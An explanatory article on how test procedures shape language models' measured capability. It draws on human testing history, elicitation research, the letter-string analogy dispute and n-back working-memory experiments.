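# How test procedures affect measured AI capability, and whether standardised administration prevents underestimation

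## What it means to give a test to a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. Researchers measure what it can do through capability evaluations, in which they give it a set of tasks, record its responses and convert them into a score. Developers and regulators use these evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and prospective users use them to judge whether it can automate a particular task (Carro, Mester et al., *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

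A test score depends on both the model and the protocol, meaning the full set of procedures the tester follows, from the wording of the instructions to the scoring rule. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester asked badly, allowed too little room for an answer, or withheld a tool that the task requires. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case involving CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, which let a program write more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. When Project Naptime put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo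 is an old model now, but the case shows how far a score can fall below a model's capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions.

### Standardised administration in human testing

Psychologists met the same problem with people more than a century ago. In *Manual of Mental and Physical Tests*, Whipple (1910) complained that investigators had not agreed on their methods and too often did not know what they were measuring. When two of them got conflicting results from ostensibly the same test, he wrote, the cause was almost always some seemingly trivial difference in how they had given it. In one of his examples, schoolchildren cross out a certain letter wherever it occurs on a page. Telling a class to work as fast as they can puts more weight on speed than telling them they will be timed with a watch, and the results differ, though an examiner may think the two instructions are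 equivalent.

Whipple's remedy was what testers now call standardised administration, in which every test-taker gets the same written instructions, examples, time limits and scoring. He advised examiners to check that the instructions were easy to understand and then memorise them. He thought even clear instructions were not enough, because most mental tests are unfamiliar to the people who take them. He therefore recommended a "fore-exercise" of one to five minutes to remove timidity, excitement or misunderstanding. It should be the same in length and character for everyone and use material that does not appear in the test itself. He made an exception for tests of how readily a person adapts to a new kind of task, where the fore-exercise should be left out because the person would already have done some of the adapting that the test is meant to measure.

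Under these rules, identical conditions make scores comparable, and the practice exercise ensures task comprehension, which means that the test-taker is attempting the task the tester intended. A procedure can make scores comparable without ensuring comprehension, for example when its instructions confuse everyone equally.

In its mass testing of recruits in 1917, the United States Army tried to make sure that men understood what they had to do. According to New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, the plan was to give literate recruits a written examination, the Army Alpha, and to give a pictorial one, the Army Beta, to illiterate men and those who had failed Alpha. A man who failed Beta as well was to have an individual examination before anyone drew a conclusion from his failures. In the Beta's maze test, a demonstrator traced a path in front of the room, took a wrong turn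 on purpose and waited for the examiner to correct him before he finished. This let recruits who knew no English see what counted as a solution and what counted as a mistake.

Present-day intelligence tests keep the practice. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a battery, a set of tests that an examiner gives together and interprets as a profile or a combined score. For the fourth edition, the publisher, Pearson, made several changes with older adults in mind. It added teaching items "to ensure understanding of tasks", simplified the vocabulary of the spoken instructions, enlarged the pictures, and reduced the role of hand movements and bonus points for speed. A person with weak eyesight should not lose marks on a reasoning item because the drawing is small. The drawing's size is an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty that is not part of the ability being tested. Pearson also gave the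 test to a sample of 2,200 people in 13 age bands. Examiners compare an individual's result with theirs, which makes sense only if the individual took the test in the same way as the sample.

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) warns that scores become less accurate and less comparable when directions, testing conditions and scoring do not follow the same detailed procedures. It distinguishes reliability, the consistency of measurements when the procedure is repeated, from validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of the scores. Construct validity concerns interpreting a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. A fixed procedure helps with reliability, but it can consistently measure something other than that ability.

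### One test item from start to finish

Suppose a test item asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10, and offers four answers. The correct answer is B, "2 hours 35 minutes". Everything about the test has to reach a language model in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it begins to answer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones.

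The prompt usually opens with system instructions, which set the rules for the whole session. Here the tester can, for instance, require a single-letter answer or ask the model to work through the problem first. Demonstrations, which are solved examples of the same kind of item, may follow. The tester chooses how many to include. A prompt with several is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. Demonstrations are the nearest equivalent of Whipple's fore-exercise, although the model only reads them, while Whipple's schoolchildren worked through theirs.

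Testers then add the question, usually with a template, a pre-written frame into which a program inserts one item after another. They choose whether to include the four options or leave the question open, so that the model has to produce the duration unaided.

The model then generates a response one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The tester must also choose a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during the task. If the model reaches that limit while still working, the response ends before it gives an answer. Whipple faced a similar choice when testing schoolchildren. He preferred to let each child finish the same work and to record how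 long it took, but accepted that testing groups required a fixed time limit.

The model returns free text, and a program has to find the answer in it using an extraction rule that the tester chooses. A strict rule might accept only a single-letter response. If the model writes that the journey takes two hours and thirty-five minutes but never mentions B, the program finds no answer and records a failure.

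To score a response, the tester compares the extracted answer with the key. This is easy for the train question, but the tester still has to decide whether to mark a missing answer wrong or check the response again. Essays and other open-ended work have no simple key, so the tester chooses a person or another language model to judge them. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the test-taker, because models tend to favour their own output.

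Finally, the tester averages the scores over all the items. If the tester runs each item more than once, they also choose whether to take the mean of the runs or give credit if any run succeeded. Repeating items like this is hardly possible with people, because they remember the first sitting. A model that starts each run from the same prompt, with no record of earlier runs, can take the same item a thousand times.

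*CreditAudit* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate and choose between models, puts the whole sequence into one expression. Let *x* be the question, *y* the correct answer and π the protocol, which in that paper covers the system prompt, the required output format, any demands on style and other instructions. Model *m* produces a response *r* with some probability, and a scoring function *h* gives the response a mark between 0 and 1. The expected mark is

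$$c_m(x,y;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_m(\cdot\mid x,\pi)}\big[h(r,y)\big]$$

and for a multiple-choice item it equals the probability that the extraction rule returns the correct option. Imagine that the model works out the right duration in 90 of 100 runs, but in 20 of those 90 gives it in words without the letter. Under the strict rule the expression comes to 0.70, and under a rule that also accepts the duration in words it comes to 0.90. The model's arithmetic is the same in both cases. Since π appears on both sides of the equation, there is no value of *c* for the model alone, and the paper accordingly describes capability as "not a protocol-free constant". That is a narrower use of the word than the one given above: *c* measures expected performance under a stated protocol, while capability in the wider sense concerns what the model could do under a suitable one.

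Many current tests require more than one response. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for example, the tester places the model inside a scaffold (often called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, manages the text it has in view and controls when it stops. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up the token budget. Naptime changed the scaffold in the GPT-4 Turbo example.

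### Equal conditions and best performance

Elicitation is work done after training to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and using scaffolds in which several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have.

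The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given protocol and its score after better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI systems, traces the idea to the AI Security Institute and to two research organisations that test AI systems, Apollo Research and METR. It reports that in METR's 2024 work on certain multi-step tasks, changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes from one version of a model to the next. It concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the performance. The gap may not stay that large. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that models trained specifically for multi-step work may come to depend less on scaffolds, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

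How much elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. A company choosing between two models, or a researcher tracking progress over several years, wants to compare models under equal conditions, so the protocol should stay fixed. However, *CreditAudit* points out that a ranking under one protocol does not show whether a model is strong in general or only under that protocol, in which case its performance would drop sharply if the instructions changed.

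A regulator who asks whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack needs instead to find the most that the model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability elicitation as a search for the score that represents the full capabilities likely to be within reach of a motivated bad actor, who may rewrite prompts, use more computation on each answer or train the model further. The tester now adapts the protocol to each model, which makes the scores somewhat less comparable. The search has no natural stopping point, because there will always be another way to improve the model's performance, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough. The AI Security Institute standardises the search itself. In its checklist, it asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, repair egregious failures, exhaust the promising prompt techniques and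 report negative results as well as positive ones. Testers can then put comparable effort into two models even if the prompts differ.

The two purposes can lead to quite different figures from the same responses. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) presents each question in several paraphrases. It measures "latent maximum capability", the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and "reliable capability", the share that it answers correctly in every wording. The first figure was substantially higher than accuracy on the original wording, so the models could answer some of the questions they had apparently failed when those questions were reworded. The first figure matters most to a tester looking for hidden ability, and the second to someone who intends to rely on the model's answers.

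### Why a score is usually a lower limit

Evaluators usually read a score as a lower limit on ability. Barnett and Thiergart reason that completing a task shows that a model can do it, whereas a model that fails may still succeed after further training, with a better scaffold or through a kind of interaction that nobody has tried. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of a model's ability. Even the lower limit is most secure for tasks like those in the test. A model that scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions can be expected to score about the same on further questions from that set, but the score is a less secure guide to work outside the laboratory, which does not come from a standardised set.

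For some purposes, a model's failure on a test can still support a conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, when the concern is misuse by people, it would be enough in principle for evaluators to be better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition.

A score can be read as a lower limit on a model's ability only if the right answers come from that ability. This assumption fails under contamination, when test items were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce remembered answers and may score higher than it would on new items of equal difficulty. The assumption also fails when answers leak during the test, for example when a model with internet access finds the published solutions or when the scaffold can open a folder containing the answer key.

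Lucky guesses have a similar effect. A model that knows the answers to a fraction *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. Giving credit for the best of several attempts increases the error. A model that guesses independently on ten paraphrases of one four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so a tester who searches for a model's best performance on such questions has to correct for chance before calling the result an ability.

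## Why a low score does not by itself show a missing ability

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses these cases to illustrate the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that, for Chomsky, competence was a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance was the speaker's use of that knowledge, which is subject to limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue.

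Millière and Rathkopf reword the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence in this sense is close to what evaluators mean by capability.

The two students show that a score can mislead in either direction. According to Millière and Rathkopf, language model researchers guard almost exclusively against mistaking good performance for competence, probably because they want to restrain people who see human qualities in software. The opposite mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failing a test of some competence always shows that the competence is missing.

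### Three ways to hide competence

Millière and Rathkopf name three kinds of factor that can lower a model's score without being part of the competence being tested. The most familiar is the auxiliary task demand. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement. Asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English also requires it to judge grammar. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They add that a demand can be trivial for a person but serious for a model.

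A test-time computational bottleneck is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues, which repeats an internal processing step as many times as the tester chooses. In one test sentence, someone who makes lamps out of jars and glow sticks needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model had to name that thing. After a few repetitions it gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks", but after more repetitions "glow sticks" had the higher probability. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have recorded a failure of common sense.

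Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that could solve the task. Nanda and colleagues studied networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network could learn a general method for adding and still do badly on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its performance improved once further training had removed those memorised answers.

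Millière considers interference from a competing mechanism the factor closest to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, because it arises within the system. He accepts that poor test conditions can also lead researchers to underestimate a model, but does not regard that as quite the same thing. For someone interpreting a low score, the difference mainly affects what can be done about it. A tester can reword a question or allow more computation, but may find no prompt that switches off a competing mechanism.

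### Matching the conditions for people and models

Comparisons with people raise a further problem, because people rarely take a test without preparation. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", where "are" has to agree with "keys" across several other words. People did better. But Lampinen pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the sentences with no context. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people were tested on. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a fair comparison must place similar auxiliary demands on both, as comparative psychologists try to do when they test different species.

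Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, concludes from the same case that a model should get any instructions people need to do well, but no more in-context training than the people it is compared with. If people do well with no training during the session, a model must do well without in-context training before anyone calls it human-level. Researchers may depart from this rule for theoretical or practical reasons, but Ivanova asks them to justify the difference and highlight it when reporting their results.

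### The dispute over letter-string analogies

In one kind of analogy problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 many of these problems, along with number puzzles called digit matrices, and found that it matched or beat university students on most types. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the work with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the effects on the digit matrices.

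Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) altered the letter problems to make them less like anything on the internet, and also gave the new problems to people to check that they were valid. Wu and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called such variants counterfactual tasks. A model with a general procedure for arithmetic should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. If it scores lower in base 9, its procedure probably depends on the familiar base.

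Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more systematically. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and set analogy problems that used it. In other problems they replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly.

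Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also test counting. They argued that working with a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions in a list, and that language models are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run its own code, it solved the shuffled-alphabet problems about as well as people did. It got 21.7% right without the code facility and 22.5% when it had the facility but was told not to use it, so the gain came from running the code and not from some hidden instruction that came with the facility.

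The prompts, given in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the paper, also differed between the conditions. Ordinary GPT-4 had to provide only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. The 2025 paper therefore includes a condition in which GPT-4 reasoned in writing without code. Written reasoning helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still scored well below both people and the version with code. GPT-4 also correctly stated the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, which supports the view that it had trouble with positions.

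Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting, because a solver can see which letter follows *b* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They had also checked whether the models could name the next and previous letters in the unfamiliar alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one in at least 97% of cases. These results are compatible with the 10.8%, since naming a neighbour is a different task from stating a distance. The counting explanation is therefore more convincing for problems that skip a letter than for those that move one place along. Millière and Rathkopf still lean towards it. They argue that people also have to keep track of steps but can look back at the printed alphabet, which may make this much easier for them.

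The two sides also disagree about what the success with code shows. Lewis and Mitchell object that code turns the puzzle into arithmetic, which the creators of letter-string problems kept out of them. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this unprompted. Rejecting a solution only because people would not solve the problem that way would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Lewis and Mitchell's better argument is that code helped less with problems about repairing or sorting a sequence, because this concerns how general the solution is.

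Unequal preparation does not seem to explain the gap between humans and models in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The human participants tried an example problem and then saw its solution, while the models' main prompt contained no example. But the researchers also tried a prompt much like the human instructions, with a worked example and an explanation of the answer, and all the GPT models did worse with it.

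*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) matched the conditions for people and models even more closely. It gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models the same five kinds of item in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Each model could see its earlier answers, so it could learn during the test as people can, and received a worked example that the people did not. The children got 62% right with Latin letters and 67% with symbols, whereas GPT-4o fell from 85% to 48% and Claude 3.5 from 68% to 46%. Claude 3.5 was about equally good in all three alphabets at saying which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another, so a weaker grasp of the symbols' order does not easily explain its decline.

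One difference in conditions remained, because Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to 10 tokens. This left no room to work through a problem in writing, whereas people could think before they answered. Written reasoning had helped GPT-4 in the experiment by Webb and colleagues, so some of the decline may reflect limited computation. All these models are old now, and their scores are no guide to current systems. The evidence supports the conclusion that difficulty with positions explains part of these models' failure, but probably not all of it.

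### A model of misunderstanding

The following model, with invented numbers, illustrates why a score alone cannot settle such a dispute. Let *u* be the chance that the test-taker understands the task, *a* its success rate once it understands, and *g* its success rate otherwise. The expected score is

$$S = u\,a + (1-u)\,g$$

Suppose a model understands what to do on only 40% of the four-option questions in a test. It answers 90% of those correctly and guesses on the rest, getting a quarter of them right. Its score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51. A weaker model that always understands the task but answers only 51% of the questions correctly gets the same score.

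Suppose the tester now adds demonstrations that raise the confused model's understanding to 0.95 and change nothing else. The confused model's score rises to about 0.87, while the weak model's stays at 0.51 because it already understood the task. Demonstrations can distinguish the two models in this way only if they leave *a* unchanged. If they also teach the weak model a method it lacked, its score can rise just as much.

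| Model | Before demonstrations | After demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | *u* = 0.40, *a* = 0.90 | *u* = 0.95, *a* = 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.87 |
| Weak, learns nothing | *u* = 1, *a* = 0.51 | *u* = 1, *a* = 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Weak, learns the method | *u* = 1, *a* = 0.51 | *u* = 1, *a* = 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.87 |

With a separate estimate of *u*, testers can calculate *a* from the score, using *a* = (*S* − (1 − *u*)*g*)/*u*. A score of 0.51 implies *a* = 0.9 if a comprehension check puts *u* at 0.4, and *a* = 0.51 if the check puts it at 1. Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking about neighbouring letters, though their questions covered only one part of understanding an analogy problem. Testers can also choose demonstrations that explain the task without teaching the method. Webb and colleagues showed their human participants an example that used neither the shuffled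 alphabet nor any of the changes in the real problems, much as Whipple recommended for his fore-exercise.

Even a perfect estimate of *u* does not isolate the ability of interest, because *a* in this model also depends on every auxiliary demand other than comprehension. For example, a test-taker that understands a letter-string problem and can see the analogy, but loses its place in the alphabet, has a low *a*. A tester needs other means to separate the ability from these demands.

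### Whether anything could refute the claim

If a tester can always blame a failure on the test, the claim that a model has a hidden ability cannot be disproved. The analogy dispute shows how easily this could happen. In the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Counting letters cannot explain the drop, and GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. A defender of the model could suggest that a program trained to continue text finds a gap easier to fill when it comes last. That may be true, but without an experiment it is not a good reason to discount the low score.

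The claim that an obstacle lowered a model's score becomes testable when its defender names the obstacle and predicts what will happen without it. Webb and colleagues did this, and their explanation would have been weakened if GPT-4 had still failed with code or had done just as well when told not to use it. Millière and Rathkopf also maintain that whether a model has a given competence is an empirical question. They think examining the mechanisms inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor is lowering its score.

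Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though no finite number of experiments can eliminate every possible obstacle. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that each serious attempt to remove an obstacle has a 60% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. After three independent attempts have failed, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to 0.4³/(0.4³ + 1), or about 6%. Failures on three rewordings of one prompt would be much weaker evidence, because they could all have the same cause.

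### Help that supplies the ability

If a teacher explains long division during a test, pupils who could not divide beforehand will give better answers. Demonstrations in a prompt may likewise teach a model the task during the test, in which case the higher score does not show that the test without them underestimated the model.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined the internal workings of three small models. The models had to complete patterns of arbitrary words under one of two rules: repeat the first word at the end, or repeat the second. With one example of the first rule, Gemma 2-2B got 17% right, and with ten it got 99%. Wessel then took activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, from runs with ten examples and copied them into the corresponding parts of the network during runs with one example. This raised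 accuracy to 88%. Copying them into runs with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%.

Wessel concludes that the mechanism for following the rule was already in the weights and that the examples supplied its input. The examples were still essential, because a prompt without them does not indicate which rule applies. In the illustration above, they mostly raised *u*. The result concerns very simple rules, and Wessel leaves open whether richer kinds of reasoning work the same way. It therefore shows that help can reveal an ability, but not that it usually does.

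Ivanova's rule can be used when nobody can look inside the model. If people manage a task with brief instructions and one practice item, a model that needs ten solved examples has not matched them, whatever effect the examples had on it. By the same standard, GPT-4's success with code does not show that it can solve letter puzzles under the conditions people face. But that success is evidence against inferring, from its failure without code, that it is generally unable to reason by analogy. The rule does not apply when a regulator wants to know the most a model can do.

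### Applying the same doubt to successes

People who look for excuses when a model fails may accept its successes without question. Millière and Rathkopf complain of the opposite bias in their field, but they do not ask for leniency. They treat both successes and failures as "defeasible evidence", which later findings can overturn, and would not credit a model with competence at addition if it merely looked up memorised sums.

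Several of Ivanova's other recommendations guard against high scores that don't reflect the ability being tested. Researchers should check what a model may have learned about the test in training, avoid famous items, include control conditions that expose shortcuts, and see whether success carries over to different tests of the same ability. Her case study is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence with "large" in place of "small". The test-taker has to say what "it" refers to. By 2020 language models scored over 90%. Elazar and colleagues then removed either the first half of each sentence or the two things that "it" might refer to, so that the models lacked the information needed to answer. The models still scored above chance, which means that part of their success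 came from word associations.

In the equation for *S*, such shortcuts raise *g*. A model that understands nothing but uses a shortcut that works 80% of the time will score 0.8, and demonstrations can raise its score further if they make the shortcut easier to find. An improvement after adding demonstrations could therefore come from easier use of a shortcut, better understanding or a newly learned method.

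Millière also argues that human and model errors should be treated equally. Researchers sometimes attribute a person's mistakes to inattention but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before they credit it with the same competence. Ivanova recommends giving people exactly the same items and wording as the models. People scored 75% on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which makes 75% a fairer benchmark for GPT-4 than 100%. GPT-4 still scored 30 percentage points below the human result.

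## Experiments on explanation, demonstration and practice

Testers who suspect that a model misunderstood a task can explain the task better, demonstrate it or let the model practise, and then see whether the score changes. Psychologists often take all three steps with people before an experiment starts. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tried them with language models on a memory test from which other researchers had concluded that GPT-3.5 could hold only about three items in memory.

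### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places before it. If *n* is 2 and the letters are *f, k, f*, the answer for the last letter is "identical". The person has to remember the last *n* letters and update them with each new one. Psychologists therefore use the task to measure working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person works with it.

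Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave the n-back task to GPT-3.5, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They tried several prompts, some with feedback or written reasoning, and concluded that its working memory had a limit of about three, apparently similar to that of people. The comparison is odd because a letter disappears from a person's screen but stays in a language model's prompt, where the model can in principle look it up at any time. Hu and Lewis suspected that GPT-3.5 had not been doing the task the researchers intended.

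The n-back experiment reused the same letters. It had 50 trials of 24 letters for each value of *n*, and eight letters in each trial matched the one *n* places earlier. The model had to name both letters before saying whether they matched, as in "f and k are different", so a wrong response showed which earlier letter it had compared with the current one. Each trial began with written instructions and a demonstration sequence of 24 letters with the correct responses. The model then received a new sequence, one letter at a time.

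All eight models named the right letter every time on 1-back, but their results on 2-back and 3-back fell into three groups. In the table, the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

| Models | Right letter, 2-back | Right letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 32B | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51–57% | 36–43% |
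| Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 81–99% | 84–93% |

### Errors that fit another task

A low score in this table could still mean a poor memory, so Hu and Lewis checked whether the models' wrong answers would have been correct in a different version of the task. When the instructions asked for the letter two places back, Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, almost always named the letter one place back, which is the correct answer in the 1-back task. Hu and Lewis argue that if a person made such systematic errors, a psychologist would conclude that the person had misunderstood the task.

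They also measured comprehension without relying on the model's own responses. Suppose the prompt asks for 2-back and the letters so far are *k, t, k, r*. The correct response to *r* names *t*, while a model doing 1-back would name *k*. Hu and Lewis wrote out complete sets of responses for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back and calculated how probable the model considered each set. Let $P_{n,m}$ be the average log probability of the letters that would be right in *m*-back when the prompt asks for *n*-back. The model has picked up the right task if

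$$\arg\max_m P_{n,m}=n,$$

which means that the responses it finds most probable are those for the task in the prompt. Hu and Lewis calculated this with the instructions alone and again with the demonstration added, for one model from each group.

Llama 3.1 70B preferred the correct responses when it had only the instructions for 2-back, and the demonstration strengthened this preference. Gemma 2 27B preferred 1-back responses when it had only the instructions, but preferred the correct ones when it also had the demonstration. Qwen 1.5 14B preferred 1-back responses in both cases, although the demonstration weakened that preference. The results for 3-back were similar.

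These models all received the same words and the same solved example. Without the example, Gemma would have scored low for reasons that had little to do with its memory, so the demonstration prevented an underestimate. But a tester who followed a fixed protocol exactly, giving every model an explanation and a demonstration, would still have recorded Qwen's misunderstanding as a memory failure.

A model may prefer the wrong responses because it cannot find the letter two places back, rather than because it misunderstands the task. In a further experiment, Hu and Lewis had the model recite the current letter, the previous one and the one before that, and then give its verdict. Even the weakest group improved greatly, though it still lagged somewhat on 3-back. These models could evidently find the earlier letters when the format led them through the steps. But the new format made the task both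 clearer and easier, so the improvement cannot show how much of the earlier failure was misunderstanding. Hu and Lewis include the experiment only for comparison, because people doing n-back have no time to recite all the recent letters.

Hu and Lewis also looked inside the models, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to settle such questions. The models are transformers, which assign weights, called attention, to earlier parts of the text as they produce each new token. In Qwen 2 72B, the most relevant component gave 72% of its attention to the correct earlier letter, compared with 39% in the weaker Qwen 1.5 14B. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the best performer, no component gave the correct letter more than 9%. Hu and Lewis say this difference puzzles them, and attention is clearly not a general test of whether a model has understood.

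### Losing the task midway

Gemma 2 27B understood 2-back after seeing the demonstration, but it named the right letter only 57% of the time. Hu and Lewis plotted its responses letter by letter and found that most fitted 2-back at the start of a sequence, but responses that fitted 1-back became more common about halfway through. On 3-back, the model began correctly but soon gave responses that fitted 2-back.

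Hu and Lewis wrote the first part of Gemma's responses and let the model continue. When those responses followed 1-back instead of the assigned task, Gemma became more likely to continue with 1-back, and the effect grew with the number of such responses. Correct responses did not shift it towards the assigned task as strongly. A model's earlier answers become part of its prompt, so a few mistakes can act as demonstrations of the wrong task.

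Hu and Lewis attribute GPT-3.5's poor results to the same kind of drift. GPT-3.5 scored much like Gemma, but they publish letter-by-letter curves only for Gemma. They claim only that poor comprehension and drift explain the low scores "at least in part", so a real limit on memory could also contribute. Gong has continued to argue that such a limit exists. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang propose that the attention mechanism causes it, and they trained simple transformers on the task to test the idea. These networks had no instructions to misread, which removes one of Hu and Lewis's objections. However, this does not show that a chat model given the task in words fails for the same reason.

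Drift is harder to excuse than misunderstanding at the outset, because it may be part of what the test is meant to measure. If the tester wants to know whether a model can follow an instruction through a long piece of work, the test should count drift as a failure. Drift is an auxiliary task demand when the score is supposed to measure something else, such as how many letters a model can retain. It also doesn't fit the simple equation for misunderstanding in the previous section, which assumes a fixed chance *u* that the test-taker understands, whereas Gemma's grasp of the task weakened as the sequence went on.

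### Two kinds of practice

Hu and Lewis next gave Llama 3.1 70B harder versions of the task, up to 10-back. In one condition they gave it a single demonstration at the level of the test, as before. In the other they demonstrated 1-back, then 2-back and so on up to the level of the test, a progression that machine learning researchers call a curriculum.

| | 8-back | 9-back | 10-back |
|---|---|---|---|
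| Right letter, one demonstration | 75.25% | 66.08% | 57.1% |
| Right letter, rising difficulty | 79.83% | 80.17% | 71.67% |
| Right verdict, one demonstration | 83.33% | 78.25% | 71.92% |
| Right verdict, rising difficulty | 90.08% | 90.08% | 84.75% |

Accuracy on the verdicts overstates performance, because only eight of the 24 letters in a sequence match and a model that always answered "different" would be right 66.7% of the time. On 10-back, Llama was barely above that level with one demonstration but well above it with the progression.

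Better comprehension probably does not fully explain the gain. With one demonstration, Llama already assigned the highest probability to the correct responses at every level up to 9-back, so it seems to have been doing the right task on 8-back and 9-back, where it also improved. The second condition changed both the number of demonstrations and their order, giving the model ten solved sequences before the 10-back test instead of one. Hu and Lewis did not test ten demonstrations all at the 10-back level, so the results cannot show whether rising difficulty helped or whether any ten examples would have worked as well.

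The other kind of practice was closer to that used in a psychology laboratory. The model received sequences of four letters and wrote out its answers. After each attempt, it was told whether it was right and given the correct answers and an explanation. The test began once the model had got two sequences in a row completely right within ten attempts.

Qwen 1.5 14B never managed two in a row. In its 2-back transcript, it compared most letters with the one immediately before, and the corrections did not change this. After some of them, it began adding the feedback's explanatory phrase, "The letter 2 steps ago was", to its answers, but still named the letter one step back.

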